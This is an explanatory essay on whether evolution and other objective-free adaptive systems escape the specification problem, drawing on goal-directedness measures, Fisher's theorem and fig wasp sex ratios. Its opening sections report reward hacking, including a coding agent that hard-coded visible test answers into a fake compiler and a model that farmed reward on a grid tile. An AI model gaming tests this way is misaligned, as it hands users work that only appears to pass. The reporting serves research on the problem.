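# Do adaptive systems without explicit objectives escape the specification problem?

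## What counts as an objective, and what the specification problem is

The specification problem is the difficulty of stating an objective that, when a system pursues it, gives the designers what they want. Engineers meet this problem whenever they build a machine or program to raise a score, because the score is a stand-in for what they care about. Some systems adapt without a score. Species evolve, ecosystems change as their members do, self-copying programs compete for computer memory, and certain search algorithms keep what is new rather than what is best. These systems seem to escape the specification problem because nobody wrote down an objective that could be wrong. Whether they do depends on what "objective" means, and people use the word in several ways.

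The problem is easiest to see where there is a stated objective, meaning a goal or score that a designer writes down and builds the system to pursue. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set AI coding agents to write large programs from scratch. One task was a compiler for the language C, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents could see one set of tests, and an automatic search favoured the versions that passed more of them. The researchers held back a second set, which combined the same features the way real users would. In one run, the agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the answers in a 2,900-line table, and produced a "compiler" that just looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible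 tests and none of the hidden ones. The search chose it over the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "specification gaming" (also commonly called "reward hacking") for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. They had collected around 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block upside down.

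Drafting the specification more carefully helps only sometimes. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task, but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. Krakovna and colleagues also count the training environment as part of the specification, since a bug in a simulator can create a loophole just as a badly chosen reward can. This broad definition matters because an artificial system with no written score still has an environment that someone chose.

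### The aim, the rule and the product

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three levels at which a system can have something like a goal. The first is the designer's aim ("ideal objective"), which is what the people who build or run the system want from it, including that it do no harm. The second is the selection rule ("explicit incentives"), which determines which variants the process keeps, copies or reinforces. The third is the product's own goals ("agent incentives"), which are what an organism or agent pursues once the process has produced it. Hunger is a goal at this third level, and human desires in general have drifted some way from reproduction, which evolution selects for.

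On this scheme, the specification problem is the gap between the designer's aim and what the selection rule favours. The rule need not be a score. In ordinary machine learning, the rule is close to a direct translation of the aim. Someone who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. In a process meant to go on inventing, Ecoffet and colleagues write, the rule is more of a speculative hypothesis about which pressures will produce something the designer values. An experimenter who wants intelligence might set up a world in which organisms merely survive and reproduce, hoping that intelligence will help them do so. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this experimenter to the regulator of an economy.

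The gap may then be wider than in the compiler case, and it is certainly harder to measure. Zhao and colleagues could measure theirs because they could write a second set of tests. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, measured the gap in a small grid game, where a language model earned reward for stepping onto arrow tiles and a hidden score tracked progress around a circuit. One model stepped on and off the same tile and got a hidden score of about 13, while a model that completed laps got 48. Both studies needed someone who could say exactly what success would have been, which a designer who hopes to be surprised usually can't do.

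### What "no objective" can deny

The claim that a system has no objective can mean that nobody wrote one down. It can also mean that the system has no as-if objective, a quantity that nobody wrote down but that the system reliably raises, so an observer can use it to predict the system's behaviour. Or it can mean that whatever the system produces has no goals.

None of these denials implies another. The run that produced the fake compiler had a stated objective, but the resulting lookup table pursues nothing. A tree in a field has no stated objective, yet it grows toward its full height and resumes after someone cuts off a branch. Products can also have goals when the process that made them has none. Suppose a species has three types of fighter, and each type beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. The first type spreads until the second displaces it, then the third displaces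 the second, and then the first returns. No measure of the population's make-up can rise throughout the cycle, because the population returns to where it started, yet every animal in it still pursues food and mates. A stated objective doesn't guarantee an upward trend either, because a designer can write down a score and build a search too weak to raise it.

Researchers easily switch between these senses. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, describe open-ended AI as lacking an objective. They also warn that a badly structured process could drive it towards an undesired goal, and that the goals it pursues may change over its lifetime. These claims are consistent only if "objective" means something written down and "goal" means something else.

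### Any behaviour maximizes something

It is hard to deny that a system has an as-if objective, because every system can be described as maximizing something. We can record everything a system does, then define a quantity that equals 1 if events go exactly as recorded and 0 otherwise. The system maximizes that quantity. The same construction works for a falling stone or a run of coin tosses, so the claim that "evolution must be optimizing something" is true but uninformative.

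An as-if objective worth the name has to pass a stricter test:

1. Someone can name the quantity in advance, before seeing the behaviour it is meant to explain.
2. After a disturbance, the system returns to raising it.
3. The assumption that the system is raising it predicts behaviour better than a plain description of the mechanism does.

The third condition comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Someone playing against a chess computer does better to assume that it is trying to win than to trace its circuits. For Dennett, this usefulness justifies talk of goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) recommends taking the stance toward AI agents for the same reason.

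MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end equally often. To predict what the mouse would do if it were after the cheese, without assuming it is perfect, they construct a family of model mice. Each gets the cheese with some fixed frequency and is otherwise as random as possible. The probability that a model mouse makes a given move is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the value of the result and β measures how reliably the mouse pursues it, from 0 for a mouse that moves at random to infinity for one that never errs. They choose the β that best fits the real mouse, then calculate how much better that model predicts the mouse's moves than a coin toss would.

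If a mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the average log-probability of its moves is −0.50 under the best-fitting model and −0.69 under the coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is its goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum here, and one that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always turns left scores 0 for the goal of reaching the cheese, because the cheese is on the left only half the time. It scores the full 0.69 for the "goal" of turning left. This is the triviality problem again. More generally, MacDermott and colleagues state that, given a rich enough choice of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.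 *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes measuring instead whether a policy looks near-optimal for many sparse reward functions (ones that give a reward in only a few situations), which is easier to compute.

Neither device quite settles whether the left-turning mouse wants to be at the left end. We can find out by moving the mouse somewhere else and seeing whether it comes back, which is the second condition.

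Alex Flint bases a definition of optimizing systems on that condition in *The ground of optimization*. An optimizing system tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess x and repeatedly adjusting x in whichever direction lowers (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A tree does qualify, and Flint points out that no part of the tree is "doing" the optimizing.

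Under Flint's definition, persistence alone doesn't count as an objective for living things either. If it did, everything that still exists would be pursuing an objective. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes goal-directedness in organisms as a tendency to maintain or recover the conditions for their own existence, in contrast to a target that a designer assigns. The tendency to recover distinguishes organisms from things that merely persist, such as a rock on a beach, which has no tendency to reassemble if someone breaks it.

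A ball in a valley passes Flint's test, but few people would say it has an objective. The third condition excludes the ball. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, the ball stops short of the bottom, as gravity and the shape of the ground would predict and the supposed goal would not. Flint then imagines adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball down. The robot lifts the ball over the barrier, and the goal becomes the better guide, especially for an observer who knows nothing about the robot's wiring. MacDermott and colleagues' number can't be used by itself to make this distinction, because it compares the goal only with random guessing, not with an account of the mechanism, so a mouse that turns towards a smell by reflex scores the same as one that plans.

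Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that such measures capture how well a formal model fits a system. They replace the cheese a mouse is pursuing with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so that random movement and perfect pursuit look alike. They also ask how an observer could tell whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, or not to be hungry. These are good objections to a single score for how goal-directed a system is, but they are weaker against a claim about one named quantity. The observer chooses the quantity but can still be wrong about it. Where several quantities fit equally well, as with the cheese and the hunger, the evidence doesn't yet distinguish between them.

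The newest work also looks inside the system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that there is no established method for attributing goals to agents. They had a language model move through grid mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the maze made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests that it was pursuing the goal and not relying on some quirk of the layout. But when they left a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. They could also decode a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity. That kind of inspection suits an agent with a brain or a neural network. A population or a forest has no comparable internal activity to decode, so evidence about the process itself has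 to come from disturbing it and predicting its behaviour.

### Evolution, and programs that imitate it

Natural selection requires that individuals differ (variation), that some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave (selection), and that offspring resemble their parents (inheritance). If birds spot pale beetles on dark bark more easily than dark ones, and beetles inherit their colour, dark beetles become more common even if nobody compares the beetles or wants them dark.

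An evolutionary algorithm is a program that imitates this loop. The experimenter starts with a population of candidate solutions, such as lists of numbers that specify the shape of an antenna or the connections of a neural network. The program scores each candidate with a fitness function that the experimenter wrote. It discards the low scorers and copies the high scorers with small random changes, sometimes mixing parts of two parents. Then it scores the new generation and repeats, often for thousands of rounds.

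In biology, "fitness" means an organism's reproductive success, expected or actual, whereas in an evolutionary algorithm it is a score calculated beforehand to determine which candidates reproduce. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm therefore has a stated objective and is as open to specification gaming as any other method. The search that selected the fake compiler worked in much the same way. A language model generated variations, results on the visible tests determined which versions were selected, and each new version inherited its parent's code.

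To remove the stated objective, an experimenter has to take out the fitness function or make it reward something other than progress. The experimenter can let programs copy themselves and compete for space, or keep candidates because they differ from earlier ones, but both methods still have a selection rule.

### Open-endedness

Researchers who remove the target usually hope for open-endedness, the capacity of a process to keep producing new and varied results indefinitely. Biological evolution is the model for it. The term is hard to define because novelty alone is easy to produce, as with a television showing static, which never repeats a frame.

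Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system's results and tries to predict later ones. Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting the result at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The results are novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some still later T′ with L(t, T′) greater than L(t, T). So if the observer stops learning, there will always be a later result that is harder to predict. The results are learnable if L(t′, T) is smaller than L(t, T) whenever t′ falls between t and T, so watching for longer always reduces the expected error. A system is open-ended for that observer if its results are both novel and learnable.

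Television static fails on novelty because once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, nothing further is surprising. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails on learnability because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The observer has to choose the measure of error before seeing the system, for the same reason that an as-if objective has to be named in advance. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the time span. AdA, an agent that learns games in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, shows little that is new after about a month of training, and Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that span.

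A system with a stated objective can meet this definition. Hughes and colleagues' first example is AlphaGo, which its designers trained to win at Go and which learned to beat the best human players. Sheth and colleagues adopt the same definition but then contrast open-ended AI with systems that have a reward function, a contrast the definition doesn't support. The contrast does matter for prediction, though. A spectator who couldn't guess AlphaGo's next move could still expect it to win, because the spectator knew what its training rewarded. Without a stated objective, the spectator would need some other basis for predicting the result, such as an as-if objective that passes the test or long experience of how similar systems have turned out. Whether safety gains could justify giving up the predictive value of a stated objective is a separate question.

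Anyone who wants to know whether a particular system escapes the specification problem therefore has to find out several things about it:

- What does the process select, and did a person choose that rule or the environment in which it operates?
- Does any quantity reliably rise, by the stricter test?
- What did people want from the system, if anyone wanted anything?
- Where did the outcome part from that aim: between the aim and the selection rule, or between the rule and the goals of whatever it produced?
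- Could anyone have foreseen the outcome, in detail or only in its general direction, and from what evidence?

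## Natural selection in a population: does fitness rise?

Natural selection has no explicit objective, so an evolving population can have only an as-if objective. The obvious candidate is fitness, which here means the average number of offspring that individuals of a given type leave. Mean fitness is that number averaged over the whole population. If mean fitness reliably rose, an observer could predict the direction of a population's evolution without tracking its births and deaths.

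The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes a Darwinian version of the triviality problem. If "fittest" just means "left the most offspring", the fittest leave the most offspring whatever happens. The choice of average also matters. Suppose one organism leaves two offspring every year, another alternates between one and three, and their descendants do the same. Both average two, but after two years the steady line has four descendants and the alternating line has three. The examples below assume conditions that don't vary from year to year, so the plain average is enough.

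### The adaptive landscape

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a walk through hills. The population's position represents how common each allele (variant of a gene) is, and the height of the ground there represents the population's mean fitness. Selection moves the population uphill until it reaches a peak, which may be a low one separated from the highest by a valley.

Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* distinguishes two claims about whether selection maximizes fitness. The first is that a population settles at a stable equilibrium only where mean fitness is at a maximum, and that every such maximum is a stable equilibrium. The second is that selection reliably pushes a population that isn't at equilibrium towards higher mean fitness. Neither claim implies the other. Mean fitness could rise for a while and then stop short of a maximum, or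 a population might stay at a maximum if it got there, but selection might be unable to take it there.

Mean fitness can't fall in a population of organisms that reproduce asexually, as long as each type has a fixed fitness and there is no mutation. Suppose half of a population leaves two offspring each and the other half leaves one, so mean fitness is 1.5. In the next generation, two-thirds belong to the more fertile type, which raises the mean to 1.67. The gain of 0.17 equals the variance in fitness (0.25) divided by the mean (1.5). This formula holds for any number of types, and the gain can't be negative because a variance can't be. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the same result and shows that mean fitness rises until only the fittest of the original types remains. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) adds a second term to the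 formula for the effect of mutation on the mean, and harmful mutations can make that term negative.

Sex makes the calculation harder, because offspring get a mixture of their parents' genes. The simplest case has one gene with two alleles, A and a, and each individual carries two copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the rule for the next generation. If p is the frequency of A, q = 1 − p is the frequency of a, and the three kinds of individual (AA, Aa and aa) have fitnesses w₁, w₂ and w₃, then the new frequency of A is

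p′ = (w₁p² + w₂pq) / (w₁p² + 2w₂pq + w₃q²).

The denominator is mean fitness, the height of the landscape.

Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard example. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies have a serious disease. Suppose that, on a scale where the best type scores 1, AA scores 0.9 (no protection), Aa scores 1 and aa scores 0.2. The rule takes the population to p = 8/9 from any starting mixture of the two alleles. Mean fitness there is about 0.91, which is the top of the curve and the highest value that random mating allows. A population of only Aa individuals would score 1, but it couldn't last, because half of its children would be AA or aa.

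The starting allele frequencies can also determine which fitness peak the population reaches. If AA has fitness 1, Aa 0.8 and aa 0.9, a population in which A makes up less than a third of the alleles loses A and settles at a mean fitness of 0.9. Its mean fitness would have to fall to about 0.87 before it could rise to the higher peak at 1.

Birch notes that the resting and climbing claims hold in this one-gene model if mating is random, the types differ only in their chances of surviving, and fitness doesn't depend on how common the types are. The proof requires all three assumptions.

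### Two genes are enough to break it

In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran analysed a model in which fitness depends on two genes together. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists three results from it. Mean fitness doesn't depend on the allele frequencies alone. The population's resting points don't in general coincide with the peaks or other level points of mean fitness. Mean fitness can also fall from one generation to the next.

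A simplified version shows the cause. Each organism carries one copy of each of two genes, with A or a at one and B or b at the other. The combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1, and the mixed combinations Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.5. The population starts as half AB and half ab, so its mean fitness is 1. Half of all matings are between an AB and an ab, and half of the young from those matings are mixed, because each gene comes from either parent at random. A quarter of the new generation is therefore mixed, and the mean falls to 0.875. The mixed types leave only half as many offspring as the others, but mating produces them faster than selection removes them, so the mean falls again, to about 0.84.

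All four alleles stay at 50%, so the population stays at the same point on Wright's map. Its height still changes, which means a map of allele frequencies has no single height at that point. Moran concluded that adaptive topographies don't exist, and later work by Warren Ewens and Samuel Karlin supported him. Birch calls both claims "extremely dubious" once fitness depends on more than one gene.

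### When fitness depends on the neighbours

The problem so far comes from sexual inheritance, but a more basic one arises even without sex, when an organism's success depends on which other organisms it meets.

Suppose individuals meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Offspring are the same type as their parent. The number of offspring follows a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, two defectors have 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none.

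If p is the share of cooperators, a cooperator has 3p offspring on average and a defector has 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Mean fitness is p × 3p + (1 − p)(1 + 4p) = 1 + 3p − p². It rises with p, from 1 when everyone defects to a maximum of 3 when everyone cooperates.

At p = 0.9, cooperators average 2.7 offspring and defectors 4.6, and the mean is 2.89. Cooperators therefore make up 0.9 × 2.7 / 2.89, or about 0.84, of the next generation. The same calculation, repeated, gives:

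| Generation | Share of cooperators | Cooperators' offspring | Defectors' offspring | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Selection alone, without mutation, drift or environmental change, takes the population from near the top of the fitness landscape to the bottom. Defectors take over, but even they end up worse off, with 1 offspring each instead of 4.6.

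Mean fitness can rise on the same landscape if one rule changes. Suppose a cooperator and a defector who meet split the 5 offspring equally, with 2.5 each. Mean fitness is still 1 + 3p − p², but cooperators now always have more offspring than defectors, and mean fitness rises to 3. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) connects this difference to symmetry. In models where fitness comes from encounters between pairs, mean fitness rises if each type gets as much from an encounter as the other type does. The alleles in the one-gene model meet this condition because two alleles in the same body share its fate, but the prisoner's dilemma doesn't, because a defector gains by leaving the cooperator with less.

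Under other patterns of frequency dependence, a population can settle stably at a minimum of fitness, as in a 1967 model by Sacks that Birch cites, or never settle, as in the rock-paper-scissors cycle described earlier.

### Selection can drive a population extinct

Selection depends only on how many offspring each type has relative to the others, so it doesn't protect the population's size. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma were a fifth smaller, the shares of cooperators and defectors would change exactly as in the table. A population of cooperators would still grow, with 2.4 offspring each. But once defectors had replaced them, the defectors would have 0.8 offspring each, and the population would halve about every three generations until it died out.

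A population can adapt in a way that undermines its own survival, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* models plants and fungi that trade nutrients. Under some conditions, an individual gains by taking up a resource that it doesn't need but its partner does. Individuals that do more damage have an immediate advantage over those that do less, so the damage escalates and both populations quickly die out.

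Evolutionary suicide is common in ecological models, but *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that researchers have rarely studied it in living populations. One exception, described in *MyxoEE-2*, is an experiment on the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* that Fiegna and Velicer published in 2003. When food runs out, these bacteria exchange chemical signals, gather into fruiting bodies and form spores. Some strains cheat. They make too little of a signal to form many spores alone, but when mixed with cooperators, they use the cooperators' signals and form proportionally more spores.

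The experimenters mixed each of three cheater strains with cooperators, starting with 1% cheaters, and took the mixtures through five cycles of growth in a rich broth followed by five days of starvation. Some cheaters and cooperators coexisted. In other cases the cheaters' success made the population crash, and the cheaters died out while some cooperators survived. One cheater instead mutated into a new cooperator, named Phoenix, that displaced the original cooperators and resisted cheating.

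The experiment confirms that selection within a population can cause it to collapse. Its results are less clear-cut than the models' because cooperators could survive the crash. Populations with the same starting proportions also had different outcomes, which suggests that the outcome depends on details of each strain. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) add that allele frequencies can change as fast as population size, and conclude that the evolution of social genes can strongly affect a population's resilience, especially when its environment is deteriorating quickly. A forecast of population size that ignores evolution could therefore be wrong within a few generations.

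### What Fisher's theorem holds fixed

This seems to contradict the best-known theorem in the field, R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection". Fisher, a statistician and geneticist, stated in 1930 that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness, and he compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics. Since a variance can't be negative, Wright and many others took the theorem to imply that mean fitness never falls.

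Fisher objected to this reading. In 1941 he insisted that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness, and he had himself constructed an example in which it declines. For decades few people could make sense of both the theorem and the objection. In 1972 George Price proposed that the theorem concerns only part of the change in mean fitness, and Ewens brought this reading to wider attention in 1989. In its version for separate generations, the theorem is:

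partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / mean fitness.

*The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen, 2018) uses an example to show what "partial" means. A gene has two alleles. Individuals with two copies of the first allele have fitness 1.2, those with one copy 1.0 and those with none 0.9, and they make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the population. Mean fitness is 1. The straight line that best fits fitness against number of copies, weighted by how common each type is, has a slope of about 0.143, so each extra copy is associated with about 0.143 more offspring on average. Fisher called such a slope an average effect. The variance in the population of the fitnesses predicted by the line is the additive genetic variance, here 0.0114.

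Selection raises the average number of copies per individual from 0.80 to 0.88. If each copy still adds an average of 0.143 offspring, mean fitness should rise by 0.08 × 0.143, or 0.0114, as the theorem requires. The actual change is 0.0074 if the parents mate at random and 0.0220 if they self-fertilize, because the way they mate affects how the alleles pair up. The theorem's figure is the same in both cases, and is the change that would have occurred if average effects had kept their old values.

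The theorem also holds for the prisoner's dilemma, where the partial change equals the variance in fitness divided by its mean. At p = 0.9 the variance is 0.325, so the partial change is 0.325 / 2.89, or +0.112. This is how much the mean would have risen if cooperators had kept having 2.7 offspring and defectors 4.6 while defectors became more common. But both numbers dropped because everyone met more defectors. That lowered the mean by 0.187, so the total change was −0.075. Over the whole run, the partial changes add up to about +1.4, while mean fitness falls by 1.9.

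### Whether the partial change is the work of selection

Price interpreted the partial change as the part of the total change that natural selection causes, though he expressed reservations in the same paper. If he was right, a form of the claim that fitness rises still holds, because selection always pushes fitness upward even when something else pushes it down. Samir Okasha defended a version of this view in 2008. On his account, the partial change is the change selection produces in a constant environment, where an allele's "environment" includes all the other genes it might occur with. A fall in an allele's average effect then counts as a worsening of its environment.

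Ewens rejects the idea that the partial change measures selection's effect, and Birch agrees. In many populations, an allele's average effect depends on how common it is, which selection changes. For example, while the sickle-cell allele is rare, nearly everyone who carries it has one copy and benefits, so its average effect is positive. As it spreads, more people have two copies, so its average effect falls to zero. It would become negative if the allele spread further. Selection causes this whole shift by making the allele more common, while the malaria and the fitness of each genotype stay the same.

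Birch therefore thinks Okasha's qualification adds nothing in the cases that matter, because selection can't act in a constant environment if its action changes the environment. Saying that mean fitness would rise if average effects stayed fixed just repeats that the climbing claim holds when genes don't interact and fitness doesn't depend on frequency. Ewens offers a more modest use for the theorem. The partial change is the part of the total change that someone can calculate without knowing who mates with whom, as in Grafen's example.

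Grafen gives the two strongest replies. The first is that some changes in mean fitness aren't due to selection. If every individual in a population had the same number of offspring, there would be no selection, yet mating could still regroup the alleles and change the average height. The same regrouping can change mean fitness, and a measure of selection should leave that change out. The first fall in the two-gene example, from 1 to 0.875, is of this kind, since all the parents were equally fit. The second reply is that selection acts only on the fitnesses organisms have now, so later changes in those fitnesses shouldn't count as part of its present effect, even if selection causes them.

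The argument about mating is convincing, but the argument about foresight is less so, because a cause can have effects that nothing foresaw. In the prisoner's dilemma, the drop of 0.187 happened only because defectors had more offspring than cooperators. Grafen accepts that selection can lower mean fitness when fitness depends on frequency, and cites Richard Dawkins's discussion of aggressive "hawks" invading a population of peaceable "doves". So the two sides agree about what happens to the population but disagree about how to attribute the change to its causes.

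Ewens and Sabin Lessard answered Grafen in *The left-hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2019), and Ewens, in *The fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2024), still called the theorem "certainly the most controversial" result in its branch of population genetics. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that Fisher's split is an instance of simple algebra. When a quantity is the product of b and x, its change is b times the change in x, plus the new x times the change in b. In Fisher's case, x is the frequency of the genes and b is their average effects. The algebra doesn't determine which term to credit to selection, and Frank thinks that choice is partly subjective. He sees no way to settle the disagreement between those who find the split misleading and those who find it useful, and recommends understanding both views.

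Frank also compares Fisher's method with gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which adjusts each parameter according to the effect it would have if the others stayed the same. In ordinary training, the measure of error stays the same from step to step, so small enough improvements add up. Fisher's theorem does not include a fixed measure of this kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each generation's improvement changes the fitnesses used to measure it.

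### An as-if objective under some conditions

Natural selection doesn't in general act as if its objective were to raise mean fitness. In the prisoner's dilemma, we would predict full cooperation on that assumption, but the population evolves to full defection. Fisher's theorem doesn't supply an as-if objective either, whichever side is right about causes. An as-if objective must be a quantity whose level rises, and the theorem gives only a rate, the partial change in mean fitness. In one population whose mean fitness fell by 1.9, the partial changes add up to +1.4, but nothing about the population rose by 1.4.

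Mean fitness does pass all three parts of the stricter test, however, when each genotype's fitness stays fixed and inheritance is simple, as it is with one gene and random mating or with asexual reproduction. Symmetrical encounters also suffice. In the sickle-cell example, an observer can name the quantity in advance. If migrants shift the allele frequencies, the population returns to p = 8/9. The observer can locate that resting point by finding the peak of the mean fitness curve, without knowing where the population started or working through the generations.

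Other quantities that might replace mean fitness also have limits. The share of defectors rises in every generation of the prisoner's dilemma, but we know to track it only because we have already worked out how the game goes, so it adds nothing to a description of the mechanism. Baez (2021) proved a modified version of Fisher's theorem for fitnesses that depend on the population's make-up in any continuous way. It relates the variance in fitness to how fast the mix of types is changing, but it doesn't predict where the mix will go, since a population cycling through rock, paper and scissors obeys it too. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) proposes a quantity, intended to be more fundamental than mean fitness, whose expected value doesn't decrease when selection is weak, so the resulting principle is still conditional.

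If fitness means the number of surviving offspring, mean fitness can't keep rising for long, because no population can grow forever. Frank suggested in 2012 that a deteriorating environment must usually cancel out the gains from selection, and the American Society of Naturalists reports that Engen and Sæther expressed this idea mathematically in 2024. Crowding is the simplest example of such deterioration. Grafen shows that if a population's size is constant, its mean fitness is 1 every year, even while selection changes its genes.

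Birch suspects that it is a mistake to look for one maximization principle that covers all of natural selection. He would rather find out which conditions make fitness rise and check for them case by case. Asexual bacteria in an unchanging flask come closer to those conditions than most wild populations do. He also argues that because some traits come close to the best that was feasible, the conditions for maximization probably held, at least roughly, while those traits evolved. A well-adapted trait is therefore evidence about a population's past, but a much weaker guide to its future, since the same conditions might not last.

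The prisoner's dilemma population is perfectly predictable even though it has no useful as-if objective. But the prediction requires the full table of payoffs, and an observer who knew only that "the fittest survive" could not tell whether the population was about to grow or collapse. An experimenter who set up such a population hoping it would thrive would face the same problem. Selection would favor relative success, and how far that diverged from the experimenter's aim would depend on the payoffs in the environment they had built.

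## Organisms: do they act to maximize their fitness?

In the prisoner's dilemma population, mean fitness fell almost to its lowest possible value, yet by the end each defector was doing as well as it could. A cooperator among defectors would have had no offspring, while a defector had one. So the trait that is best for each organism, given what the others do, can be the worst for the population. Birch separates the claims about mean fitness from the claim that individuals maximize their fitness. The claim about individuals is that a population reaches a stable equilibrium only when every organism has the feasible trait that gives it the most offspring. If that is right, fitness could be an as-if objective for organisms even though it isn't one for populations.

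Behavioural ecologists, who study how animals' behaviour affects their survival and reproduction, usually assume that animals act to maximize their fitness. Birch quotes a textbook claim that "individuals should be designed by natural selection to maximize their fitness". The assumption is convenient because ecologists rarely know which genes affect a behaviour, so they can't calculate how those genes will spread. But they can list the behaviours open to an animal, work out which would leave the most offspring, and check whether the animal does it.

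This way of thinking doesn't require the animal to have fitness in mind. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist might explain that they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that the bee is responding to its hormones and has no such desire. "Want" here is shorthand for the reason the behaviour evolved.

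The honeybee also shows that counting an animal's own offspring isn't enough to measure its fitness, since most workers have none. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed a broader measure, inclusive fitness. It counts the offspring an animal has without help from others, plus the extra offspring it enables its relatives to have, weighted by how closely the animal is related to each relative. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more. Full sisters in most species have a relatedness of ½, so the animal loses 1 and gains 3 × ½ = 1.5, and genes for this kind of help can spread.

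### A prediction about fig wasps

The share of sons among an insect's offspring is one of the few traits for which the theory gives a number. A female fig wasp can control this share because fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized ones become sons. She crawls into a fig, lays her eggs and usually dies there. Her sons mate inside the fig and, in most species, never leave it, while her daughters fly off to find other figs. If she is the only mother in the fig, her sons compete only with each other, so she does best with just enough sons to mate with all her daughters and chew an exit hole. If other mothers have laid eggs there too, her sons can also mate with the other mothers' daughters, so she does better with more sons.

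Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, give the standard formula for the best share of sons when n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in a fig:

share of sons = (n − 1)/n × (2h − 1)/(4h − 1).

Here h is the harmonic mean number of mothers per fig across the population, an average that gives more weight to small numbers. If h is very large, the second fraction is ½, and the formula gives 25% sons for two mothers and 33% for three. When h is small, many wasps mate with their siblings. Inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, which lowers the best share of sons further.

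Pentz (2020) tested the formula on *Ceratosolen galili*, a wasp that breeds in sycamore figs, by letting one, two or three females into figs on a tree in South Africa's Kruger National Park.

| Mothers in the fig | Figs counted | Predicted share of sons | Observed share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | just enough to serve the daughters | 0.14 | 0.12–0.15 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17–0.20 |
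| 3 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24–0.28 |

This is a good result for a formula that contains nothing about the wasp's genes or nervous system, although the two-mother figs fall slightly short of the prediction and the samples are small. The pattern is also widespread. Greeff and Kjellberg compiled 36 data sets on 25 species, and the share of sons fell with a second mother in only 2 of the 33 data sets that allowed the comparison. On average, the observed share was 0.015 below the prediction with two mothers and 0.043 below it with three.

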